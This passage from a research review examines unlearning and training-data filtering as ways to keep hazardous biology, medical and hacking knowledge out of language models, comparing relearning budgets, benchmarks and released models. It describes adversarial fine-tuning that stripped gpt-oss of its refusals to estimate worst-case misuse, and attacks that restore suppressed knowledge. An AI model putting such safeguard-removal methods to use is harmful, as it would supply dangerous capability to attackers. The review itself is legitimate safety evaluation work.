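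In response, Gao and colleagues tied each class's weights in the last layer to the average activations for that class, which stops a method from succeeding by changing the last layer alone. The strongest version lowered probe accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 31.16%, while accuracy on the remaining classes stayed at 91.79%. They consider it an advantage that probe accuracy on the forgotten class is far below the retrained model's 77.35%. Under retrain equivalence, this result overshoots the target, because the features a retrained model learns for other classes would make the forgotten class easier to recognize.

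Other researchers doubt that an unlearned model has to resemble a retrained one internally. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compared models layer by layer and found that early layers are similar in retrained, unlearned and original models, and that most changes occur in later layers. It concludes that unlearning can succeed without changing the network's layers in the same way as retraining. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) accepts the comparison with retrained models but criticizes the measure. A low CKA score can mean that the unlearned model kept features retraining would have dropped or that it lacks features retraining would have added, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. The paper therefore compares features in each direction, and between groups of models, because a single retrained model may not be a stable reference.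 For one small vision transformer, retrained models still resembled each other much more closely than any unlearned model resembled them.

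## Larger models trained on filtered corpora, compared with unlearned ones

The models trained on filtered Wikipedia articles were too small to answer questions about hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained models 27 times larger, with 6.9 billion parameters, and kept training until the unfiltered one could answer about half the questions in a standard test. They also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, so unlearned models can be compared directly with a filtered baseline at a more realistic size.

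### What the filter removed and what the test measures

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages and then on a final 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions. Nearly a third of this final portion was academic, so a filter that covered only the web pages would have missed a rich source of biology text.

The filter begins with a list of 6,178 terms, such as "coronaviruses" and "viral assembly". A language model extracted candidate terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology, and the researchers kept those that occur mostly, or at least fairly often, in such papers compared with ordinary biology papers. A small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents then determines whether to remove each document that contains two or more listed terms. The stricter version skips the classifier and removes all such documents.

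The two main filtered models both used the stricter filter on the web pages but differed in the final stage. The "strong filter" used only the word list and removed 9.36% of documents, while the "weak filter" added the classifier and removed 4.96%. To keep the amount of science about the same, the researchers replaced the documents removed by the weak filter with others that contained listed terms but that the classifier had judged harmless.

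The test was WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. It has 1,273 four-option questions on subjects such as virology, genetic methods and the history of bioweapons. The questions are only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so a high score doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon.

A model can also score well without having learned the facts. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, against 25% for random guessing. Three language models given only the options, without the questions, scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the 405 questions that all three answered correctly, which left 868. They also made a version that doesn't show the options. The model's choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability after the question, adjusted for length. This works for 1,076 of the questions, since an answer such as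 "all of the above" makes no sense without the other options.

| Model | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | Other 868 questions | Options not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

Filtering lowered scores most on the shortcut questions, so recognizing the likely answer among four options apparently takes some knowledge of biology too. On the other 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 18 percentage points above chance and the filtered models scored 9 or 10 points above it, so about half of the advantage over guessing remained. Almost none of it remained when the options were hidden. The filtered models may have used ordinary biology to rule out wrong options, or the filter may have missed some relevant text.

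A never-trained model can score above chance on this test. When the options were visible, the circuit-broken models scored below the filtered ones, so circuit breaking lowered their scores more than was needed to match the never-trained baseline.

The filtered models' lower scores could also have come from seeing fewer multiple-choice questions in training. To check, the researchers gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models about 99,000 extra practice items, after removing any that contained listed terms. Both models gained about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap stayed the same. Filtering did little harm to general knowledge. On MMLU, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered one 44.8% and the strongly filtered one 43.2%.

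### What further training brings back

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on papers from the collection behind the WMDP-Bio questions, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. The circuit-broken models returned to roughly the unfiltered model's score after a small part of this training. The researchers estimated the filtered models' advantage at more than a factor of ten.

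Training on unrelated Wikipedia text gives even clearer evidence of suppression. It didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, so they evidently learned nothing relevant from it. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, so the answers that came back must have depended on knowledge still in the weights. Without the filtered models as a control, someone could have argued that the Wikipedia text had supplied the facts.

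O'Brien and colleagues call a model tamper-resistant if it stays below the unfiltered model's score after the extra training. They don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, and they acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could probably run thousands. The supply of good training material may be a tighter limit than the number of steps. Producing the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000, and material on truly dangerous methods would presumably be harder to assemble.

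A user who can find the filtered information elsewhere may not need to train the model on it, and could put it in the prompt instead. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract, which shows that they could still use facts they lacked.

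Circuit-broken models often failed to answer questions even when given a passage containing the answer. This makes them safer against a user who can look things up, but less like a model that never saw the topic. An open-book test can therefore reveal over-forgetting that ordinary questions don't detect. If a never-trained model can use a passage and an unlearned one can't, unlearning has removed or blocked more than the facts themselves.

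Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected models better than either method alone against several attacks, including prompts with worked examples. But no combination withstood further training followed by an open-book test. The further training undid the circuit breaking, and the abstract provided in the test supplied the information that filtering had kept out of the training data.

These results concern factual knowledge, and filtering seems to work less well on behavioral tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested 1.7-billion-parameter models that another group had trained with and without toxic and harmful text. The filtered models were only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests than the unfiltered ones, and they were easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. The researchers suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn a precise scientific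 fact, but can pick up rudeness or willingness to comply from many kinds of text. If so, a topic-filtered model is a much better never-trained baseline for virology than for toxicity.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents wastes data when only part of each is about the target topic. If an article on growing vegetables indoors contains one sentence about salmonella, a document filter must either keep that sentence or throw out the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, aiming to remove medicine while keeping biology, a closely related subject.

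Their classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of documents. Even in documents that a separate classifier flagged as medical, about half the tokens were non-medical. To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that can often be described in words. They identified 600 medical features in a larger model and marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the marks to neighbouring tokens with weaker medical signals, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count as medical, not just "catheter". They trained a smaller classifier on these labels and ran it on the full corpus.

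The marked tokens were filtered in two ways. With masking, the model still reads a medical word as context but isn't trained to predict it. With removal, a placeholder replaces the word, which breaks up the surrounding sentence but means the model can't learn from the word even as context.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. The model trained with token removal did as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. On the scale that Shilov and colleagues used for Wikipedia, these are compute penalties of about 97% and 99.99%. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering also harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did.

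The difference between filters showed in the models' answers to health questions. Asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model named contaminated food but listed the wrong bacteria. The model trained with masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. All the filtered models scored near chance on two multiple-choice medical exams, so those scores alone would have hidden much of the difference.

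Rathi and Radford tested relearning by training the filtered models, and one unlearned using RMU, on papers from PubMed, an archive of biomedical research. They trained each model until it predicted held-out papers as well as the unfiltered model did before any such training. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the model trained with masking 3 times as many, and the one trained with removal 13 times as many.

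The verdict on RMU therefore depends heavily on which filtered model serves as the baseline. RMU falls only a little short of document filtering but far short of token removal. Its loss on medical text before relearning was also misleading. It was about three times as high as that of the model trained with token removal, but most of this difference disappeared within a few steps of relearning.

Relative to pretraining compute, larger models needed less medical text to catch up, and the amount fell faster with model size for RMU than for filtering. An experiment on small models could therefore make RMU look closer to a filtered baseline than it would be at a larger size.

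Filtering must also start at the beginning of training. In smaller models, waiting until 40% of the way through training to mask medical tokens made filtering about ten times less effective. A model trained first on the full corpus and later on filtered text is therefore a poor substitute for one that never saw the topic.

As with the image classifiers, removing a subject from a model's training data doesn't prevent the model from recognizing it. Linear probes could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, though they did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease in models trained with token filtering. Recognizing the broad subject was enough for refusal training to work. After Rathi and Radford trained the largest models to decline health questions, the token-removal model declined new health questions about twice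 as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more questions on other subjects.

### Models that are harder to teach than filtered ones

O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on filtering by adding false information. They had a language model rewrite hazardous-biology papers with incorrect facts and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and sometimes the models scored higher on hazardous biology. The false papers may have made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary and so better at exploiting the test.

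Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with gradient ascent. They used the same kind of web corpus as Rathi and Radford, again with medicine as the target, and trained models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. They ranked documents by medical content with a classifier and removed the highest-scoring ones, which made up 20% of the corpus's tokens. In the main experiments, after every 50 steps of ordinary training on the remaining documents, they took one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5%. This added about 2% to the training compute.

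The table shows how many million PubMed tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on held-out PubMed papers. RMU and DETER were both used in addition to document filtering.

| Model size | Document filtering | With RMU afterwards | Token removal | With DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
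| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the DETER model needed about 20 times as many tokens as the filtered one to catch up during relearning. The RMU model needed only about a fourteenth as much training as the DETER model. Scores taken before relearning would have misleadingly put RMU ahead, because it had raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions slightly more than DETER had.

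Timing seems to matter more than the choice of loss. Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to the finished 521-million-parameter model, using the same medical documents and a penalty for changing its predictions on other text. Relearning then took 1.06 times as many tokens as with filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times when they applied the ascent steps during pretraining. This is possibly because ordinary training continues between ascent steps during pretraining and can rebuild useful abilities while the model still has little medical knowledge to rely on.

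DETER made models somewhat worse at related subjects. At the largest model size, it left the loss on correct answers to biology questions 0.59 nats per token above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. On general text, the loss with DETER was only 0.01 above the unfiltered model's.

A model can therefore resist tampering better than a filtered model does. On Lee and colleagues' robustness scale, where 1 means a model is as robust as one never trained on the skill, scores above 1 are possible in principle. But a DETER model isn't a never-trained baseline, because it trained on medical documents throughout, though in reverse. It may be harder to teach than a filtered model without knowing any less. Slow relearning is good evidence that a model has no easily recoverable knowledge, but a model that relearns more slowly than the baseline still differs from it.

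Glarou and Jaggi also tested suppression steps that imitate a never-trained model. They moved a 113-million-parameter model's predictions on medical text towards those of a smaller model trained only on the filtered corpus. Gradient ascent produced more resistance to relearning than this method did, for the same harm to performance on general text. The comparison used only one relearning run per model, but it suggests that imitating a never-trained model and making relearning difficult are different goals.

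The 20-fold advantage is tentative because Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once. They also used gentler suppression at the largest size than at the other three, so the table doesn't show the effect of size alone. The amount of relearning was small in every case. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the largest model saw in pretraining.

### Why relearning budgets differ so much

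The filtered model with 1.03 billion parameters caught up after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were still behind after 305 million, about 3,000 times as many. The experiments differed in several ways, so these results may not contradict each other.

| | Hazardous-biology experiment | Medical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 1.03 billion parameters, about 21 billion tokens |
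| Filter | Word list, with a classifier in some versions; 8.42% of web documents removed | Classifier; documents with 20% of all tokens removed |
| Material for relearning | Papers related to the test questions | PubMed papers |
| Measure | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio questions | Loss on held-out PubMed papers |
| Threshold | The unfiltered model's accuracy | The unfiltered model's loss |
| Result for filtered models | Not reached after 305 million tokens | Reached after 0.10 million tokens |

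A less thorough filter is an unlikely explanation. On labelled test documents, the medical filter removed 99% of its targets, though it also removed a lot of harmless text. The word list for hazardous biology caught about 98% of its targets. These rates come from different test sets, so the one-point difference means little, but the medical filter wasn't obviously weaker.

Model size doesn't explain the contradiction either. As a share of pretraining, the budgets were about 0.055% and 0.0005%, which still differ by more than a hundredfold. Bigger filtered models also didn't need more medical text in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, where the budget stayed between 0.10 and 0.13 million tokens as the models grew ninefold. Results may differ in other domains. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies the question in protein models,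 using several model sizes and levels of filtering.

The subject probably matters. Medicine is broad and overlaps with the biology that the filter kept, so a filtered model may already have much of the knowledge needed to understand a medical paper. The questions in WMDP-Bio cover narrower facts, which a model is less likely to infer from other knowledge.

The measure probably matters most, because loss on a PubMed paper is an average over all its tokens, including ordinary words and the standard phrases of scientific writing. Both the filtered and the unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so neither had specialized in the style of research papers. At 1.03 billion parameters, the filtered model's loss on PubMed was only 0.21 nats per token higher than the unfiltered model's. It made up this difference in two or three training steps, which is enough to learn some of the style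 of research papers but hardly enough to learn medicine. The threshold was the unfiltered model's loss before any such training, so the filtered model could reach it by predicting style better, even if it still lacked medical knowledge.

Glarou and Jaggi's own tests support this explanation. They stopped relearning when each model first matched the unfiltered model's PubMed loss, then tested it on medical questions. Before relearning, the 521-million-parameter filtered model's loss on correct answers was 1.37 nats per token above the unfiltered model's. Afterwards it was 1.54 above, so relearning had not made the model any better at the questions. On average, it still gave each token of a correct answer less than a quarter of the probability that the unfiltered model did.

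The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They also measured loss, but their unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of biology articles that they used for testing. The filtered models had already learned Wikipedia's style from articles on other subjects, so learning it gave them no special advantage. They needed 325 to 350 steps to catch up, compared with two or three in the medical experiment. The steps differed in size, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is too large for step size alone to explain.

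With the same data and threshold, changing the optimizer for both pretraining and relearning roughly doubled the relearning budget of a 113-million-parameter filtered model, from 0.13 to 0.27 million tokens. The gap between filters also varies across similar experiments. Token removal required almost nine times as much relearning as document filtering in Rathi and Radford's largest model, but only about twice as much in Glarou and Jaggi's. Their models, filters and training methods differed, so there is no single figure for how well a filtered model resists relearning.

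DETER's advantage also depends on how it is measured. In longer tests at the two largest sizes, with up to 8 million and 16 million tokens of relearning, the DETER models stayed worse at medical questions than the document-filtered ones, so the advantage over document filtering isn't just a result of measuring loss on papers. But by the end, the models trained with token removal did about as badly as the DETER models, so the ninefold advantage over token removal in the table doesn't extend to answering questions after longer relearning.

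Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it can miss partial relearning. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 5% before further training and 30% afterwards, while a wrong answer stays at 40%. The model has learned a good deal, but it still picks the wrong answer, so its accuracy hasn't changed. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues may therefore have relearned more than their accuracy scores suggest. The team released the models, so other researchers could measure both accuracy and the probability of correct answers during the same relearning run, and give the unfiltered model the same training for comparison.

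## Released models trained on filtered data

The filtered models described so far have at most 6.9 billion parameters, but companies have also filtered the training data of much larger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, is roughly 400 times that size. Such models show what filtering does at full scale, but they are harder to interpret than experiments. A company usually trains only one version of a model it releases, so there is no unfiltered version to compare it with. If the model does badly on a filtered topic, the cause could be the filter, a refusal or a general weakness.

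Companies also disclose little about their filters. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that large AI companies avoid revealing the details of pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. For example, OpenAI's account of pretraining its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, includes only one sentence about the filter. In it, OpenAI explains that it reused a filter from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biology.

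Disclosure had improved only a little by late 2026. Moonshot named the training stages from which it removed material on cyberattacks and published a score with and without the removal. But its announcement gave no information about training data or compute, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The fullest account from a large developer still comes from an experiment at Anthropic. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the classifiers in detail, but it gives the models' size only as "medium" and omits the share of documents removed.

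The three cases differ most in what the filtered model is compared with:

| | Anthropic's experiment | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Mainly hazardous biology | Cyberattacks |
| Stage filtered | Pretraining | Pretraining | Later training stages |
| Compared with | A twin trained on unfiltered data | o4-mini, a different model | A version trained without the removal |
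| Test | Multiple-choice questions | Several biology tests | Writing working exploits |
| Result | 30.8% instead of 33.7% | No clear difference | 81.0% instead of 90.5% |

### Anthropic's paired models

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models in a pair saw the same number of examples. The models were experimental, not versions of Claude, but this comparison is the cleanest of the three.

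They tested the models on questions from WMDP, where guessing gives 25%. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an error of 0.4 points. They report this as a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above chance:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model therefore kept about two thirds of its twin's advantage over guessing. If both scores were off by 0.4 points in opposite directions, the reduction in that advantage could be anywhere from 25% to 41%. The stronger filter of O'Brien and colleagues reduced the advantage on the biology questions by 46%, which is not very different. Their filter lowered the score by more points (12.9 versus 2.9) mainly because their unfiltered model knew much more to begin with.

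The 33% figure comes from one setting of the filter. The classifier gave every document a score, and the researchers compared several score thresholds for removing documents. At the chosen threshold, performance did not drop significantly on any of the tests of harmless abilities, such as coding and general knowledge. Choosing a threshold using the same tests that measure its success can make a filter look slightly better than it is, because the choice partly reflects chance differences in the results.

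They also compared classifiers for filtering the data, rating each by its F1 score, which is high only if the classifier catches most harmful documents and most of the documents it flags are harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, scored 0.96, and a much smaller finetuned model scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they tried a two-step filter that combined the small model with Sonnet. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, so the filter had failed.

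Chen and colleagues suggest that the problem was with the test documents. A language model had written all of them, and real web pages may look quite different. A filter's accuracy on labelled documents is therefore a poor guide to how much of the targeted knowledge the resulting model will lack. The 98% detection rates reported for filters in the larger academic experiments don't establish that the models lack this knowledge, and only tests of the trained models can.

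Chen and colleagues didn't run a relearning test, and they leave open how far finetuning or information in the prompt could restore the lost accuracy.

### What o4-mini can show about gpt-oss

OpenAI applied the GPT-4o filter to gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) looked for an effect by comparing the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with OpenAI's o4-mini. The two models do about equally well on general tests of science and mathematics, but o4-mini's biology data had not been halved. They trained both models to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to be better at biology. It wasn't, and they concluded that filtering had not produced "easy wins".

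This is weak evidence against filtering, because other differences between the two models could have hidden an effect. Perhaps gpt-oss would have been better at biology than o4-mini if OpenAI had not filtered its data, and the filtering brought it down to the same level.

The comparison also mainly tests the effect of halving. Wallace and colleagues state that o4-mini's data was not halved, but not whether it went through the GPT-4o filter. If it did, both models lacked the same hazardous documents, and comparing them wouldn't reveal those documents' effect. Halving is much milder than removal, since a fact in 100 documents would still appear in about 50, which is probably enough for a large model to learn it. The result is therefore compatible with the much larger effect O'Brien and colleagues found when they tried to remove every relevant document.

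### Training gpt-oss for misuse

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI also tested what an attacker could do with it. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing time who could train the model further but couldn't build a comparable one from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests reduced refusals to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. They then gave one version a web browser and trained it on biology problems, and trained another on computer security contests.

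Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. The released model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, so that score did not measure what it knew. After the extra training, it scored above the experts' level of about 20%. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, however, the model stayed below the expert level of 54%, even though the researchers had added training data for that skill.

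The comparison model was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On four tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average. The security version did slightly better than the released model on professional contest problems, though the difference was within the margin of error, and worse than o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even this training didn't bring the model to the High level in either field.

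These tests resemble the relearning tests on filtered models, but they can't show how much filtering limited the model, because nobody gave the same training to an otherwise identical unfiltered model. The training also consisted mostly of solving problems, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on papers about the filtered topic. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that adding the filtered documents back might have improved the model further. A model with a browser may also answer correctly by searching the web, without having the information in its weights.

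The comparison with rival open models has a similar gap, because the researchers didn't train the rivals for misuse and so probably underestimated what those models could do. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as high as the released gpt-oss, and OpenAI took this as evidence that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the plans for these tests under a nondisclosure agreement. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High level, so outsiders can't check how close the model came. The review covered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether the release was wise. None of its six most urgent recommendations was to train an unfiltered twin,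 which would have meant repeating a pretraining run that, according to OpenAI, took 2.1 million GPU hours, about ten times as many as the whole HUBBLE project.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the ability to hack

Moonshot has something close to a matched pair of models, one trained with security material and one without. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general text used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and final tuning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks. The company said it did not want to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability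 In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026).

Moonshot compared the two versions on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and must write an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target machine. The version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores of 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3, and 85.7% for a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The removal put Kimi behind an open model it would otherwise have beaten, which fits Moonshot's aim, but it didn't make the model bad at hacking.

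The 9.5-point difference may understate the effect of the removal, because a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, and differences tend to shrink near the top of a scale. The share of unsolved tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the models would succeed on about 54.4% and 42.5% of single attempts, a difference of about 12 points. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this calculation is only an illustration.

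More seriously, the released model isn't a never-trained baseline. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Moonshot didn't repeat K3's pretraining without security material, so the new model could still draw on whatever K3 had learned. Rathi and Radford found that filtering does much less when it starts late. Moonshot started only after pretraining, so a small effect is unsurprising.

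K3 already had some ability to hack. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes had tested it in July 2026 with ExploitBench, a different test that also measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

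On Moonshot's test, the version trained with the security material included gained 57.2 points over K3. The released version, trained after Moonshot removed that material, gained 47.7 points, about five sixths as much. The most likely source of the released version's gain is general training in coding and long tasks. This training could have taught the model new skills that are useful for hacking, or made it better at using security knowledge left over from K3's pretraining. Moonshot's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and security text that its filter missed may also have contributed.

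The tests on gpt-oss also suggest that hacking depends heavily on general skill. When the security version failed a task, it was usually because it misjudged how long commands would take, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, not because it lacked security knowledge. Training it on 264 security challenges therefore helped little. If these general weaknesses hold a model back, training that corrects them should make it better at hacking even if none of the tasks involve security.

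Results also depend on how much information the test supplies. Anthropic's multiple-choice questions require facts that a model must already know, so a model that never read them has to guess. In Moonshot's test, the source code and the hint supply much of the specific information, and the model has to work out how to use it. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues likewise did well on biology questions once the prompt included the relevant abstract.

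Removing documents about a topic does not necessarily remove an ability that a model can rebuild from general skill. A model pretrained without any text on hacking might still write exploits if it were a good enough programmer, and an unlearned model that matched it would write them too.

To test this directly, a developer would have to pretrain two models on the same code, one with security material and one without, and then give both the same further training. The Kimi release allows only part of that experiment. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the released version's weights became public in early November, so outside researchers can now train the model on security tasks and see how quickly it improves. To judge whether it improves faster than a model that never saw security material, they would also need such a model, which Moonshot didn't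 train.

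## What it costs to build a baseline, and the cheaper substitutes

A never-trained counterpart to a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro would take a second pretraining run. Researchers can estimate the compute for such a run in advance, because training takes about

C = 6 × P × D

operations, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, a prediction uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each. In a mixture-of-experts model, P counts only the parameters that process a given token.

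O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.86-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, so the formula gives about 2.3 × 10²² operations per model. The actual number was 3.1 × 10²², mainly because the training software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. They used Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performed 558 trillion operations a second, 56% of its official maximum. One run took 15,632 chip-hours, or about five days on 128 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $31,000.

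*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) reports a run that needed nearly twice as many operations by the same formula and took three days on 512 H100s. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's figure of 2.1 million GPU hours gives a rough count of operations if its chips did as much useful work per hour as those in the biology experiment.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | 6 × P × D | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
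| Hazardous-biology experiment, one model | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 15,632 |
| FlexOlmo, public model | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²² | about 37,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | – | about 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 million |

Training a twin of gpt-oss-120b would take as much chip time as training about 134 of the biology models. Developers of the strongest models seldom publish how much compute they used. If such a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, its twin would need about 69 million H100-hours at the same rate, or four weeks on 100,000 chips.

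### The filter and its labels

Filtering the training data for a baseline also takes compute. The most compute-intensive filter that O'Brien and colleagues reported used 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the compute for one training run. About 70% of this went into preparing the classifier, mostly to have language models write and label example documents.

The share is larger when measured in chip time. Filtering used 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the chip time for one training run. The chips must have run far below their training speed, perhaps because a small classifier needs little computation. Both shares shrink as models grow, because the filter processes the corpus only once, whatever the size of the model trained on it.

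The WMDP team had already sorted about 74,000 of the classifier's labelled documents by topic. A small language model added 64,000 by rewriting some of these as lectures, exams and articles, and a larger model labelled 60,000 web pages. Anyone filtering out a different topic would first have to assemble a collection like the WMDP team's. The team spent more than $200,000 on its questions and texts, several times the assumed chip rental for one training run.

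### Why one baseline is rarely enough

A retrained model serves only one forget set, so ten deletion requests need ten baselines. Retraining is random, so each baseline needs to be trained with several seeds. Yang and Yeung's retrained models, for example, could differ by nearly 3 nats on a single fact. Changing the architecture, the training recipe or the rest of the corpus makes all the old baselines obsolete. With ten forget sets, five seeds and two recipes, a study using models the size of those in the biology experiment would need 100 baselines and about 1.6 million H100-hours, three quarters of what it took to train gpt-oss-120b.

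With small models, researchers can repeat unlearning and retraining enough times to compare whole distributions, as the (ε, δ) definition requires. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition with 1,121 teams, held in late 2023 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The original model estimated people's age group from photographs of their faces. The forget set contained every training photograph of certain people, about 2% of the training data. The organizers ran each entry 512 times and compared the results with 512 models retrained without the forget set.

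For each forgotten photograph, they recorded how confident every model was in the correct age group. A simple attack then tried to tell the unlearned models from the retrained ones, for instance by guessing "unlearned" whenever the confidence was above some threshold. If the attack mislabels a fraction a of one group and b of the other, the estimate of ε is the larger of

log((1 − δ − a)/b) and log((1 − δ − b)/a)

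If δ is negligible, an attack that is wrong half the time on both groups gives an ε of 0, and one with error rates of 10% and 20% gives log 8, or about 2.1. The organizers used the strongest attack they could find for each photograph. Each additional 0.5 in ε halved the points for that photograph, and a model that lost accuracy on other photographs got a lower overall score.

With only a few models, this estimate would be too unreliable to use. If three unlearned and three retrained models came from identical distributions, some threshold would still separate them perfectly one time in ten, making perfect unlearning look like complete failure. With 512 of each, this practically never happens.

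The competition still took a shortcut, because all 512 runs of an entry started from the same original model. In a later analysis, Triantafillou and colleagues compared several setups with 1,024 models per group, repeating each comparison 20 times to get confidence intervals. The setups differed in how many models they had to train:

| Setup | Original models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| New models for every repetition | 20,480 | 20,480 |
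| Random draws from a fixed pool | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| The same models in every repetition | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| One original model, as in the competition | 1 | 1,024 |

Only the last setup gave noticeably different scores. It underrated a method that adds no random noise, probably because runs of that method from a single starting point vary too little. The other setups ranked the leading methods the same way, so a twentieth of the training runs would have been enough. Many papers report only the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' average accuracy on the forget set. This much simpler comparison did not work, because methods with similar differences got very different scores in this analysis.

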